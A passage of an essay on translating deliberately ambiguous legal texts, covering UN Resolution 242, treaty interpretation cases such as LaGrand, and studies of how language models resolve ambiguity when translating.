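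The English text has neither "the" nor "all" before "territories". The delegates almost certainly noticed this, judging by the debate, which the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1967) give in full. Before the vote, India's delegate said that India understood the draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories", and named them one by one. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, neither accepted nor rejected this reading. He called the wording clear and told the Council that only the resolution would bind it and that each delegation spoke only for itself.

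After the vote, Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, replied to India that the resolution "does not say that which it has specifically and consciously avoided saying". The Soviet delegate agreed with India's reading. The American delegate said he had voted for the resolution, not for everyone's speeches.

The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which most readers take as "from the occupied territories". France's delegate, who had wanted a more explicit resolution, told the Council that the French text, "equally authentic with the English", left no room for ambiguity on withdrawal, since *des territoires occupés* "indisputably corresponds to the expression 'occupied territories'". But that expression, as the English record gives it, lacks a definite article, just as the English resolution does. Before the meeting closed, Eban announced that he would send his government only the original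 English text.

According to Prieto Ramos, the Spanish text first had *de territorios*, without an article, and the Council's Spanish-speaking members later changed it to *de los territorios*, "from the territories", which matched the French. He doesn't say when. Argentina was the only Spanish-speaking member at the time of the vote, and its delegate had just told the Council that he would have preferred the clearer text of an earlier Latin American draft, which had "all the territories". Whoever made the change, it brought the Spanish text closer to the wording that Argentina had failed to get in English.

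Each side has relied on the version that suits it. In *Understanding UN Security Council Resolution 242 of November 22, 1967*, the Israeli diplomat Meir Rosenne (2012) argues that the drafters left out "the" on purpose, leaving the extent of the withdrawal indefinite. He also argues that the French is an improper translation and that Arab diplomats have relied on it. Rosenne is an advocate and makes some mistakes. He writes that English and French were the UN's only official languages in 1967, but there were five official languages, and English and French were the Council's working languages. He also writes that the Council rejected a Soviet proposal for withdrawal to the pre-war lines, but according to the record, the Soviet Union chose not to press its draft to a vote.

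The lawyer John McHugo argues in *Resolution 242* that the English already means all the territories. He imagines a notice reading "Dogs must be kept on the lead near ponds in the park", which nobody would take to mean only some dogs or some ponds. The resolution itself calls for free navigation "through international waterways in the area", which he thinks obviously means all of them. These examples show that leaving out "all" is not the same as writing "some". But the notice is a general rule, and English speakers read plurals without an article differently when they describe a particular event. A newspaper report that rebels have withdrawn from towns captured in the spring can be true even if the rebels still hold a few of those towns.

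McHugo and Rosenne each find the resolution clear, but they read it in opposite ways. Lynk, in *Conceived in Law*, lists a third reading between theirs, under which Israel may keep territory only through minor border revisions. A translator in 1967 only had to see that the delegates already disagreed and look for French words that each of them could have voted for, without deciding which reading was right.

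An equally ambiguous French wording was hard to find. English can use a plural noun without an article, while French normally requires one. After *retrait*, "withdrawal", the preposition *de* merges with the definite article *les* to give *des territoires*, "from the territories". The indefinite form is *de territoires*, which Rosenne considers the better translation and which is certainly closer word for word. But French speakers mostly use that form for things they have not yet identified, and everyone in the negotiations knew which territories Israel had occupied. *De territoires* would therefore probably have suggested "from some territories". The English leaves both readings open, but each French version favours one of them.

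The Spanish translator had the same difficulty and chose the form without the article. Prieto Ramos concedes that it was less idiomatic than the English, but defends it as proper caution. This seems right, because an awkward phrase does little harm to a treaty or resolution, and *de territoires* would have been the cautious choice in French too. He also suspects that the final versions differed because diplomats revised the translations to match their governments' positions. A good translation procedure cannot prevent such revisions, but it can ensure that somebody knows about them.

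### Where grammar demands a choice

Articles are one of several places where a language may force the translator to be more definite than the source. Prieto Ramos singles out articles, expressions of indefinite quantity, modal verbs such as "should", and modifiers that could attach to more than one element.

Whether the definite article causes trouble depends on the direction of translation. Russian has no articles, so someone translating "from territories" into Russian doesn't have to decide whether to include one. Someone translating a Russian treaty into English has to make that decision for nearly every noun.

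It is also easier to translate into the language that is less specific about number. Most Chinese nouns have the same form for one thing and for several. If a Chinese regulation tells an operator to inform the competent authority, the translator into English has to choose between "authority" and "authorities", and that choice may decide whether one report is enough. Arabic has a separate form for exactly two. An English clause about "the parties" could cover two or more, so the translator into Arabic has to know whether there are exactly two.

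Translating into a language with grammatical gender can force a translator to settle what a pronoun refers to. In the invented sentence "The authority may attach a condition to the permit, but it expires after two years", either the permit or the condition might expire. The French word for "condition" is feminine and the word for "permit" is masculine, so the translator has to choose between *elle expire* (the condition expires) and *il expire* (the permit expires). The translator can preserve the ambiguity by dropping the pronoun and writing that "the period of validity is two years", which doesn't specify what is valid for that long.

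A translation can preserve ambiguity about which nouns a modifier covers but shift the doubt to a different noun. In "public schools and hospitals", the schools are public, but the hospitals may or may not be. The obvious French version, *écoles et hôpitaux publics*, puts the adjective last, so the hospitals are public and the schools may or may not be. A reviser who checked only whether the French was still ambiguous would approve it, even though private schools could now argue that they are covered and private hospitals no longer could. The translator can restore the original ambiguity by reversing the order and using a masculine term for "schools", as in *hôpitaux et établissements scolaires publics*. Few translators would do this unless they knew that the difference mattered.

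Modal verbs affect how binding a provision is. French statutes usually express a duty in the plain present tense, so "the operator shall notify" becomes *l'exploitant notifie*, which a French lawyer reads as an order. "Should" is harder to translate because it can express a duty, a recommendation or an expectation. The nearest German word in a statute, *soll*, normally binds the authority except in unusual cases, which may be more than the English drafter meant. Resolution 242 provides only that a just peace "should include" the two principles. One scholar stressed that this was not "must", but McHugo replies that the same "should" governs the duty to end the state of war, so reading it as weaker than "must" weakens both principles.

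Vocabulary can have the same effect as grammar. In Cao and Zhao's example, "liability" and "responsibility" both become *responsabilité* in French, so the text becomes more ambiguous when translated from English into French and less ambiguous when translated from French into English. Chinese translators often use *zeren* for both, and add a word for compensation if they need to mark liability.

### Explicitation

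Translators also spell things out when the grammar does not require it. Scholars call this *explicitation*. In 1986 the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka proposed that translations tend to be more explicit than their sources, whatever the two languages, especially in how they connect sentences.

The best-known evidence is Maeve Olohan and Mona Baker's (2000) finding that translated English includes the optional "that" after "say" and "tell" ("she said that she would come") considerably more often than texts originally written in English. Viktor Becher (2010) objected that this does not show that translation itself is the cause. Many languages require a word for "that" there, and translators may carry it over. They may also write more formally than novelists. Becher did not deny that translators often make things explicit, but he thought ordinary causes like these could explain it.

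In legal translation, the dangerous habit is replacing an open expression with what the author probably meant. An extra "that" seldom changes anyone's rights, and for law it hardly matters who is right about the cause. When the insurance company's editor questioned the German version, the German team answered that a literal translation existed but was not what the author meant. MultiLingual describes a product label on which the heading "Response" became "emergency response" in Portuguese, which probably helped anyone who had just swallowed the product. A translator who does the same in a treaty breaks the equal-ambiguity rule while feeling that they have done good work.

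Even sound advice can lead a translator to remove an ambiguity that is in the source. Parent recommends repeating a noun in legal translation instead of using a pronoun, to avoid creating ambiguity. This is harmless if the reference is clear in the source, but if a pronoun there could refer to two things, a translator who repeats one of the nouns chooses between them.

Prieto Ramos reports, however, that international organizations sometimes prefer translations that follow the original word for word and even in sentence structure, and that delegates may ask for literal solutions. This should reduce explicitation in treaties. It also explains some of the stiffness of official prose, which is acceptable if it keeps translators from clarifying wording that was left ambiguous as a compromise.

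### When no equally open form exists

Suppose the incident-reporting law also has a French original, with the clause *L'exploitant assume la responsabilité de l'incident*. This may mean that the operator must take charge of the response, pay for the damage, or do both. The English translator can write "responsible" or "liable", but neither word has quite the same range of meaning as the French.

One option is to translate the French with the closest English form. "The operator is responsible for the incident" is fairly ambiguous in everyday English and reads like normal legislation. But if other clauses in the English version use "liable", a lawyer will argue that "responsible" must mean something less, and an injured neighbour may lose a claim that the French would have supported.

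Translators can also add a note. Parent quotes R. Greenstein's 1997 article on legal translation, which advises keeping the ambiguity and warning of the problem in a footnote. This is clearly the best course in a translation for information, because even if the main text leans one way, the note tells readers that the French covers both ideas and that the translator had to choose. But the translator of an authentic version cannot normally add footnotes to it, so the note has to go to the drafters and revisers, and readers of the published law will never see it.

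The translator could also print both readings. "Responsible and liable" imposes two duties where the French may impose one. "Responsible or liable" is closer, but a court may wonder who gets to choose. Printing both readings works better in brackets and in a translation that has no legal force. It works only for ambiguity, because a vague term such as "undue" in "undue delay" doesn't have two distinct readings, and printing two sample deadlines would suggest a precision the law lacks.

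For an authentic version, the translator should raise the question with the drafters before the text becomes final. If nobody answers, the least bad choice is to use the closest form and record the problem for the revisers. The drafters may still keep the wording after a warning, as happened with the Warsaw Convention of 1929. The Convention limited what airlines had to pay, except where the damage came from the carrier's *dol*, a French legal term for deliberate wrongdoing. The English version used "wilful misconduct". The English delegate pointed out that this also covered careless acts done without regard for the consequences, but the wording stayed. Courts then reached conflicting decisions about when the limit applied. In 1955 an amending protocol replaced the term with a description of the conduct: an act done with intent to cause damage, or recklessly and in the knowledge that damage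 would probably result.

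## How courts read a law that exists in several languages

A translator can leave an open term open, but a court must settle what it means when a case depends on it. If two authentic versions of a law differ, the court must also find one meaning for both. In *Some problems with the shared meaning rule* (2010), the Canadian legal scholar Ruth Sullivan calls it unthinkable to have one law for English speakers and another for French speakers. Courts use different methods to find a single meaning, and under some of them, one version that is too precise can change the law for everyone.

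### Article 33 of the Vienna Convention

Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out how to read a treaty that exists in several languages. The examples below come from the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the convention is based.

1. Identify the authentic versions. These are the ones that the negotiating states formally confirmed as final, plus any others that the treaty or the parties declare authentic. Italy's peace treaty after the Second World War had authentic texts in English, French and Russian, while the Italian text was merely "official".
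2. Check whether one version has priority. Japan and Ethiopia wrote their 1957 friendship treaty in Japanese, Amharic and French, and agreed that the French would prevail if the versions diverged. Without such a clause, all authentic versions have equal authority.
3. Presume that each term has the same meaning in every authentic version. In practice this lets a reader rely on just one of them.
4. If a comparison reveals a difference, apply the ordinary rules of interpretation in Articles 31 and 32, which cover wording, context, purpose and, where necessary, the negotiating records.
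5. If the difference remains, adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose.

The Commission considered adding a presumption in favour of the version with a clear meaning, and another in favour of the language in which the states drafted the treaty. It rejected both because too much depends on the circumstances. This decision protects terms left open, because if courts always followed the clearest version, a translator who gave such a term a definite meaning in one language would fix its meaning in all of them.

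However, because Article 33 gives the versions equal authority, nuances introduced by translators can carry as much weight as the language of the negotiations. An article in CILJ, a Cambridge law journal, discusses an investment treaty between Mexico and Slovakia whose Spanish and Slovak versions no negotiator could have prepared or reviewed. The nuances in those versions come from translators who were not at the negotiations.

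### LaGrand

In 1999 Germany asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German national, while the court considered Germany's case. On 3 March the court issued an order that the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. The court later had to decide, for the first time, whether such orders, called provisional measures, are binding.

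The dispute was about Article 41 of the court's Statute, which is equally authentic in both languages:

| Subject | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| The court's power | *indiquer* (indicate) | "indicate" |
| The measures | *doivent être prises* (must be taken) | "ought to be taken" |
| Notice to the parties and the Security Council | *l'indication* (the indication) | "the measures suggested" |

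The United States relied on the English text, arguing that a court which can only "indicate" or "suggest" what "ought" to happen cannot give orders. The International Court of Justice (2001) found the French *indiquer* neutral but *doivent être prises* imperative. It noted that "ought" might mean "must", since French was the original language in 1920, but did not base its decision on that.

The court found that the versions were "not in total harmony" and turned to the last step of Article 33. The Statute exists so that the court can settle disputes by binding decisions. Provisional measures protect the parties' rights until the judgment, and if a party could ignore them, the judgment might come too late to matter. It concluded that its orders are binding and that the United States had not complied with this one.

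Strictly, Article 33 calls for this reconciliation only after Articles 31 and 32 have failed. The court turned to it almost at once and looked at the drafting records last, saying it did not need them. The records support its conclusion less than it suggests. In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes proposed letting the court "order" (*ordonner*) measures. A drafting committee replaced the word with *indiquer*. When Fernandes tried again, a subcommittee of the League of Nations refused, and its chairman said the court had no means to enforce its decisions. The judges answered in 2001 that an order can be binding even if nobody can enforce it. That is true, but the people who twice declined to write "order" may have wanted something weaker, or may have preferred not to decide.

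The judgment settled the meaning of Article 41 but did not change its text, so a translator of the Statute should still look for an equivalent of "ought". A summary written in 1999 should have reported that lawyers disagreed about whether provisional measures are binding, while one written today should report that they are. The parties to a treaty can also settle an open term after signing, because interpreters applying Article 31 take account of the parties' later agreements and of practice that shows they agree. Anyone who tests whether summaries preserve ambiguity therefore needs to know how the law stood on a given date, as well as the text.

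### The narrower common meaning

An older method looks for the meaning that both versions can support, which is often the narrower one. In the Mavrommatis case (1924), Greece sued Britain on behalf of a Greek national who held Ottoman contracts for public works in Palestine. The British-run administration had granted overlapping concessions to a company that a Mr Rutenberg was to form. The Permanent Court of International Justice, predecessor of the International Court of Justice, had to decide whether the dispute fell under an article of the League of Nations mandate for Palestine, which let the administration provide for "public ownership or control" of natural resources and public works. The French *contrôle public* could cover almost any form of supervision, but the English phrase seemed narrower.

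The court held that it had to choose "the more limited interpretation" compatible with both texts. It chose a middle sense, in which the state subordinates private enterprise to public authority as part of an economic policy. A concession to a private company could fit this sense. The court rejected the narrowest sense of the English, in which the government itself takes over an undertaking, because that would have left the French expression with no effect.

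Some jurists took the case to mean that courts should always adopt the narrower reading. The International Law Commission disagreed, pointing out that the mandate laid down Britain's obligations and was probably drafted in English. It thought that other treaties might call for a different result.

Canada has a more general rule. *R. v. Daoust*, a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada case, concerned the owner and the manager of a pawn shop who had bought goods from an undercover officer, believing them stolen. Prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. The French and English versions of the offence listed the same particular acts, such as transferring possession, but the English version added "or otherwise deals with".

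Under the *shared meaning rule*, a judge first asks whether either version is ambiguous. If only one is, the shared meaning is that of the plain version. If neither or both are, the shared meaning is normally the narrower one. The judge then checks whether that meaning fits what Parliament intended. In *Daoust* the court applied the narrower French version, under which buying goods was not a "transfer of possession", and upheld the acquittals. The legislative history showed that Parliament had wanted the broader offence, but the court held that an intention counts only if the text can reasonably support it.

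Sullivan argues that the presumption of shared meaning should not apply when one version is clear and broad and the other is clear and narrow. This seems right as a point about meaning, because two clear rules may cover some of the same cases without either rule meaning only those cases. In criminal law there is still a good reason to choose the narrower version, since otherwise someone who had read only that version could go to prison for something it does not prohibit. The reason is much weaker for a law on welfare payments, where the narrower version may deprive people of money they would receive under the other. Salembier, in the *Ottawa Law Review*, goes further and calls the whole shared meaning rule largely ineffective and potentially misleading.

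The rule's preference for plain wording is worrying for open terms. If the English version of a statute is deliberately ambiguous and a translator picks one of its meanings for the French version, a Canadian judge would start from the French meaning. The judge could adopt the other meaning only through the check against Parliament's intention. The translator's duty to keep both versions equally ambiguous therefore matters more in Canada than under Article 33.

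### Comparison and purpose in EU law

The EU's court began by calling for a look at the other language versions in cases of doubt, a rule that *Comparative Interpretation of Multilingual Law in International Courts* (Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati, 2018) traces to a 1967 judgment. Two years later, the court held that no version could be interpreted in isolation. In *CILFIT* (1982), it confirmed that all versions are equally authentic and that interpreting EU law involves comparing them. It added that a legal term may have a different meaning in EU law than in national law, and that courts must read each provision in its context and in light of the objectives of EU law.

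Taken literally, this requirement would now make a judge in a small town read 24 language versions. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the court accepted that even a national court of last resort does not have to examine them all. Such a court must still bear in mind any divergences it knows about, especially if the parties have raised them and they prove to be real.

The EU's method can leave one version with no influence. Szabados, in *The Role of Language in Legal Interpretation*, describes a case about foreign nationals who did not meet the conditions for entering the EU. The Spanish version of the regulation required the authorities to expel them, while all the others made expulsion optional. The court followed the other versions, which it thought clearly reflected the legislature's intention. In another case, a Dutch farmer had tied up calves with rope. The Dutch version of an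 animal welfare directive prohibited only metal tethers, but the other versions used a general word, and the court adopted the general meaning. Szabados complains that the court has never made clear when people may rely on the version in their own language.

### One pair of versions, different results

Suppose the incident-reporting clause has two authentic versions:

> The operator shall notify the authority of a serious incident without undue delay.
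>
> L'exploitant notifie à l'autorité tout accident grave sans retard injustifié.

The English text leaves open whether an event can be serious because of the harm it nearly caused. The French text uses *accident*, which normally implies actual harm. We assume that a judge could stretch the French word to cover an unintended gas leak that hurts nobody, but not a danger that staff averted in time. We also assume that the law is meant to prevent disasters by learning from warnings.

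| Event at the plant | Narrower common meaning | Article 33 | EU method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak injures two workers | Must report | Must report | Must report |
| Gas escapes but disperses harmlessly | No duty | Must report | Must report |
| Staff stop a dangerous rise in pressure before anything escapes | No duty | No duty | Must report |

A judge who looks for the narrower common meaning adopts the normal sense of *accident*. The Canadian rule gives the same result whether the judge considers the English ambiguous or merely broader. Under Article 33, the purpose favours a wider duty, but the interpretation must still reconcile both texts, so the duty can extend only as far as the French wording allows. An EU court could give the purpose more weight and also require a report of the averted danger, particularly if the other language versions had a word for "incident".

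These results are likely but not certain, because a Canadian judge might find that the narrow reading defeats Parliament's intention, and an EU court might refuse to punish an operator for relying on the French text. But all three methods settle a question that the English left open, and they work only if somebody notices the difference. A model that translated only the French into German could translate every word correctly, and its reader would still not learn that the averted danger was in dispute.

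### How often courts compare versions

Courts mostly work from one or two versions. Condon (2010), cited by Prieto Ramos, found that the WTO's Appellate Body had compared language versions in 22.1% of 86 reports up to October 2009. Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati extended the count to July 2016 and added two other courts. They found explicit comparisons in 37 of 137 Appellate Body reports (27%) and 19 of 163 cases at the International Court of Justice (12%). The rate was lowest at the EU's court, which made comparison compulsory but mentioned it in 510 of 16,327 judgments (3%).

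The figures need careful interpretation. In 15 of the 37 Appellate Body reports, only the parties compared versions, mostly to support an interpretation they already favoured. Judges may also compare versions without mentioning it. The EU's court works with eight times as many languages as the Appellate Body did and has a far larger caseload.

Article 33 allows courts to rely on one version because it presumes that all versions have the same meaning. When the International Law Commission discussed the rule, some members wanted interpreters to consult every version before deciding. The Commission thought this too demanding, though one member, Shabtai Rosenne, said that "a good practitioner would almost automatically compare" them. Kuner, in a 1991 article that Prieto Ramos cites, criticized courts for relying on the presumption, and Condon later agreed. If nobody compares the versions, discrepancies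 remain and may cause disputes later.

The criticism is persuasive because the presumption is weakest where people most need it. The Commission itself believed that few treaties with more than one or two articles are free of discrepancies. Comparing versions is also much faster than it was in 1991, because a language model can put several side by side in seconds. But a model that uses the English text to interpret the French may hide a difference it should report.

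### Different meanings and closed questions

Two language versions of a text can give conflicting answers to a question, or one can answer a question that the other leaves open. The English and Māori versions of the Treaty of Waitangi, New Zealand's founding document, conflict. Parent recounts that translators turned the English draft into Māori overnight on 4 February 1840, two days before the signing. In the English version, the Māori chiefs gave the Queen "all the rights and powers of sovereignty". In the Māori version, they gave her *te kawanatanga katoa*, the complete government, and kept *te tino rangatiratanga*, the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship over their lands, villages and goods.

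The Māori language had no close equivalent of "sovereignty". *Kawanatanga* comes from *kawana*, the name by which Māori knew the governor of New South Wales, and readers of the Māori Bible had seen the word there. The chiefs seem to have expected British protection while they continued to manage their own affairs. The English version suggests that they gave up their independent authority, while the Māori version suggests that they kept it. This conflict is the main problem, although each version also has its own uncertainties.

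The 2008 ceasefire between Russia and Georgia is closer to the other type. The Russian text requires the promised talks to cover the "future status" of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The French text mentions only security and stability, so it neither requires nor forbids discussing their status. According to the French account, the parties dropped the words "future status" from a draft, and a reader who accepts this may even think that the French text excludes the subject.

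The Russian wording also opened a question, because its reference to a "future" status implied that the regions might not remain part of Georgia. Calling either text more open as a whole would therefore be misleading. It is more useful to compare the versions one question at a time, recording whether the answer in each version is yes, no or unsettled. If one answer is yes and the other is no, the versions conflict in meaning, while if only one is unsettled, the other version has settled a point that the first leaves open. The French text of Resolution 242 is an example of the second case, at least for readers who find the English open.

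### Outputs without legal force

Under Article 33, a version of a treaty in another language is authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. A chatbot's translation of a treaty therefore has no legal force, and no court has to reconcile it with the original. (A machine draft gains legal force if a legislature later adopts it.) But people can act on a text that has no authority, and *LaGrand* shows how this might happen, though it didn't involve a machine.

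In 1998 the US Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, told that court in another case that jurists substantially disagreed about whether provisional measures are binding. He wrote that the better view was that they are not, which made clear that this was an interpretation. The following year he wrote to the court about LaGrand that an order for such measures "is not binding". This letter alluded to the disagreement only through a footnote that referred to the earlier brief. The International Court of Justice criticized the categorical statement, and also criticized officials for sending its order to Arizona's governor without explaining that the American position was disputed.

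We cannot conclude that the letter caused LaGrand's execution, because the Supreme Court gave other reasons for refusing a stay, including the lateness of Germany's request. But the letter had the same defect as the summary that turns "without undue delay" into 24 hours. A test of such outputs should therefore check what a reader would believe they must or may do, whatever the text's legal status. Readers cannot be expected to detect the problem themselves. Michel Doucet, who has written about discrepancies in translated judgments, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that people who read only one version will not see them, according to openparliament.ca.

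### Divergence as a signal of openness

If skilled translators rendered the same phrase in incompatible ways, the phrase may well have been open. Authentic versions can therefore help to locate open terms, and they are a natural source of test items. But they also diverge for other reasons. The International Law Commission named three causes: differences between the languages, incomplete agreement between the parties, and too little time to coordinate the texts. Of these, only incomplete agreement points to deliberate openness, while haste mostly produces errors.

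A single article can contain both deliberate and accidental wording. In Article 41 of the court's Statute, the drafters deliberately chose the soft word *indiquer* after rejecting "order". The English phrase "measures suggested" seems to be a leftover, because the subcommittee changed "suggest" to "indicate" in the first paragraph to match the French but left the second paragraph as it was. Someone who collected divergences automatically would record both, and would need the drafting history to tell them apart.

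Counting how many language versions agree is of limited help in interpreting a law. A version that differs from all the others, like the Spanish rule on expulsion, is probably a mistake. But translators often work from the same draft, so twenty versions that agree may all reflect a single decision. The differing version could even come from the only translator who noticed an ambiguity.

Comparing the language versions can also reveal an ambiguity that readers of one language would miss. World trade rules exempt certain purchases for "governmental purposes". In a 2013 dispute over Canadian renewable energy, which Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati describe, the Appellate Body found that the French *besoins* and the Spanish *necesidades*, both meaning "needs", could not include the idea of an aim or objective, although the English "purposes" can. The Appellate Body then used the context to decide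 what the provision covered.

Agreement between language versions is poor evidence that a term is clear. "Without undue delay" and *sans retard injustifié* match closely, but neither specifies how many hours an operator has to act.

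## What models do to open terms when they translate

A court can compare language versions, but someone who pastes a foreign statute into a translation tool gets one version and usually has nothing to compare it with. Whether an open term stays open depends partly on the two languages, since grammar may force a choice, and partly on how the model tends to translate. Researchers have studied these tendencies mostly on ordinary sentences. The few studies of legal texts were about other things, mainly terminology.

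### How a translation can settle an open term

The simplest way a tool removes ambiguity is by returning a single translation. *Machine translation and legal terminology* (Killman, 2023) gives the example of larceny, an American crime covering acts that Spanish law divides between *hurto*, theft without force, and *robo*, theft with force. If an American text doesn't specify whether there was force, a translator who picks either Spanish word adds a fact. A human translator can ask the client or add a note, while a model normally just gives one of the words. This follows from how the tools work, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Returning a single translation does harm only where no equally open wording exists or the model fails to use it.

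Models also tend to choose the more common reading of an ambiguous sentence. The Chinese sentence *baohu de shi ruozhe* can mean that somebody protects the weak or that the weak do the protecting. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, had eight versions of the Qwen models translate it 50 times each. Each version used the first meaning in 92% to 100% of its translations, and none ever used the second. Mo and colleagues attribute this to how often people write about protecting the weak, which is plausible, but they give no counts from the training data.

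The surrounding words can also make a model more likely to choose one reading, even when they don't settle the question. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tested translation from languages whose pronouns have no gender. In sentences about leadership, where nothing showed whether the pronoun meant the man or the woman, GPT-4 chose a masculine pronoun 4.3 times as often as a feminine one. In sentences about traits traditionally associated with women, the ratio was 1.5. The topic therefore influenced a choice that the source had left open. This is good evidence for pronouns, and something similar probably happens with other words.

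It is still a conjecture that models translate between other languages through English. *Let's Tackle This Translation Task* (Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Alber, 2026) reports that two models translating Italian law into German generally put the Italian into English first in their written reasoning. If the English step determined the result, it could narrow a term that both the source and target languages leave open. For example, the French *responsabilité* could go directly into Chinese as *zeren*, which is about as broad. If the model first wrote "liability", it might add the Chinese word for compensation and so rule out the wider sense. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one case, a model mistranslated the Italian *sintetico* (concise) as "synthetic" in its English notes but still wrote the correct German word, *kurz*, so the German there does not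 seem to have come from the English.

### The Chinese ambiguity study

Mo and colleagues built their test on a theory by the linguist Feng, who identified 18 Chinese sentence patterns that become ambiguous under particular conditions. English has such patterns too. "Saw the child with a telescope" has two readings because a telescope can be used to see a child, while "saw the child with a bag" has the same structure but only one sensible reading. Some of the Chinese patterns would worry a legislative drafter. For example, "the phone's screen and casing" leaves open whether the casing belongs to the phone, just as "public schools and hospitals" leaves open whether the hospitals are public.

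For each pattern, the researchers wrote or collected a few ambiguous examples and had language models generate more. They used grammar software to remove sentences that didn't fit the pattern. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then labelled each remaining sentence as ambiguous or unambiguous. Two people reviewed the sentences labelled ambiguous, but the researchers describe no human review of the others, so a few of those may be ambiguous. The resulting dataset, CHA-Gen, has 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 unambiguous sentences, most of them very short. The researchers then paired every ambiguous sentence with a similar-looking unambiguous one. They also used an older dataset, CHAmbi, with 1,784 pairs of longer sentences, mostly from the internet.

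The models were poor at recognizing ambiguity. When asked directly whether each CHA-Gen sentence was ambiguous, yes or no, twelve models had accuracies between 43% and 63%. Always answering "no" would have scored 58%, and only two models did better than that. Written reasoning made the answers more balanced but did not solve the problem. For a phrase that can mean either "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", Qwen3-32B listed both readings, decided that the first was more usual, and concluded that the phrase was unambiguous. A translator who reasoned this way about a treaty would notice an open term but still translate it with only one meaning.

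In the main experiment, eleven versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 simply translated each sentence into English 50 times. Some were *base* models, which have only learned to continue text. Others were *instruction-tuned*, or trained further to follow requests, like the models most people use.

The researchers then grouped the translations by meaning, since differently worded translations can mean the same thing. Existing tools missed small differences, such as the one between "fully enclosed space" and "all enclosed space", so the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge whether the translations in each of 200,000 pairs were equivalent. They trained a smaller, cheaper model on those judgements. This model compared every pair of translations of the same sentence, and a clustering algorithm grouped the equivalent ones.

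The spread across the groups gives the *semantic entropy*, a measure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023:

> *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of translations in group *i*, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model translates an ambiguous phrase 50 times. If 25 translations give one reading and 25 the other, each share is 0.5 and the entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.69. A 45 to 5 split gives an entropy of 0.33, and full agreement gives 0.

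These are the average entropies on CHA-Gen:

| Model | Base, ambiguous | Base, unambiguous | Tuned, ambiguous | Tuned, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.61 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.55 | 1.30 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.23 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.32 | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | not tested | 0.50 | 0.36 |

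Every model's translations varied more for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones, and the same was true on CHAmbi. Instruction tuning cut the entropy of the translations by roughly three quarters and narrowed the gap between the two kinds of sentence. Mo and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models overconfident and suppresses readings that the base models produce.

The averages support this conclusion less well than they seem to. Tuning reduced variety on clear sentences about as much as on ambiguous ones. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, entropy was 23% higher for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, and in the tuned version it was 33% higher. This relative gap grew in four of the five models that have both versions. Much of the base models' variety is also unrelated to ambiguity. Clear sentences are supposed to have one meaning, but their average entropy was 1.31, which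 is what nearly four equally common meanings would produce. Many of those translations must be wrong, unless the grouping method separated some that meant the same thing.

The individual examples are more convincing. *Baohu zhuren de mao* can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the first reading 40% of the time and the second 42%. After tuning, it gave the first every time, while the tuned version of the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave the second every time. A person using either tuned model would have seen only one reading, with no sign that the phrase had another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warned that models might all settle a term in the same way, or settle it differently for different users. With these models, the sentence about the weak is an example of the first problem, and the cat phrase is an example of the second.

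### What semantic entropy can miss

High entropy means that a model gives different readings on different attempts, but each translation may still be unambiguous. In the invented example with a 25–25 split, all 50 translations could be unambiguous, half of them about a guard cat and half about a cat in need of protection. Most users ask for one translation, so they would receive only one of these readings. Expressing more readings across 50 attempts therefore doesn't make the base models better at preserving ambiguity.

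Low entropy is just as hard to interpret, because a translator that always keeps a term open gets the same score as one that always resolves it the same way. If a model translates the incident-reporting clause into French 50 times and always writes *sans retard injustifié*, the entropy is zero and the standard stays as open as it was. The entropy is also zero if the model always writes *dans les 24 heures*, which adds a deadline that the original doesn't contain.

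Mo and colleagues found a version of this problem in CHAmbi, where sentences with an ambiguous pronoun often produced no more varied translations than their clear counterparts. This is probably because an English pronoun can be ambiguous in the same way as the Chinese one, so the translations matched and kept the ambiguity. Sentences with missing information were even less likely to show extra variety, which the researchers attributed to vagueness. This is a serious limitation for law, where many open terms are vague standards such as "reasonable" or "undue". High entropy can still flag a phrase that deserves a human translator's attention, but low entropy does not show that a phrase is clear.

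In an earlier study, *Detecting and Translating Language Ambiguity with Multilingual LLMs*, Mehrparvar and Pezzelle (2024) started from the idea that a good machine translator should preserve ambiguity in every target language. They recorded a translation model's internal representations of a sentence as it was translated into another language and back, then fitted a function that maps one set of representations to the other. The size of the function's error predicted with high accuracy whether the sentence was ambiguous. The model therefore seems to retain some trace of the ambiguity, even if its translation gives a single reading. This does not prove that the model represents both readings, since ambiguous sentences might just be harder to map.

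### When the right translation leaves something unstated

Zahraei and Emami's study comes closer to testing preservation, because for many of its sentences the correct translation has to leave a point open. In one Turkish example, Sally and Adam are rivals and *o* ("he" or "she") runs faster. Translating *o* as "he" would identify Adam as the faster runner, which the Turkish does not do, so the reference translation is "One runs faster." The study is mainly about gender bias, but this is also an ambiguity about who did what, like the pronoun that could refer to either a permit or a condition.

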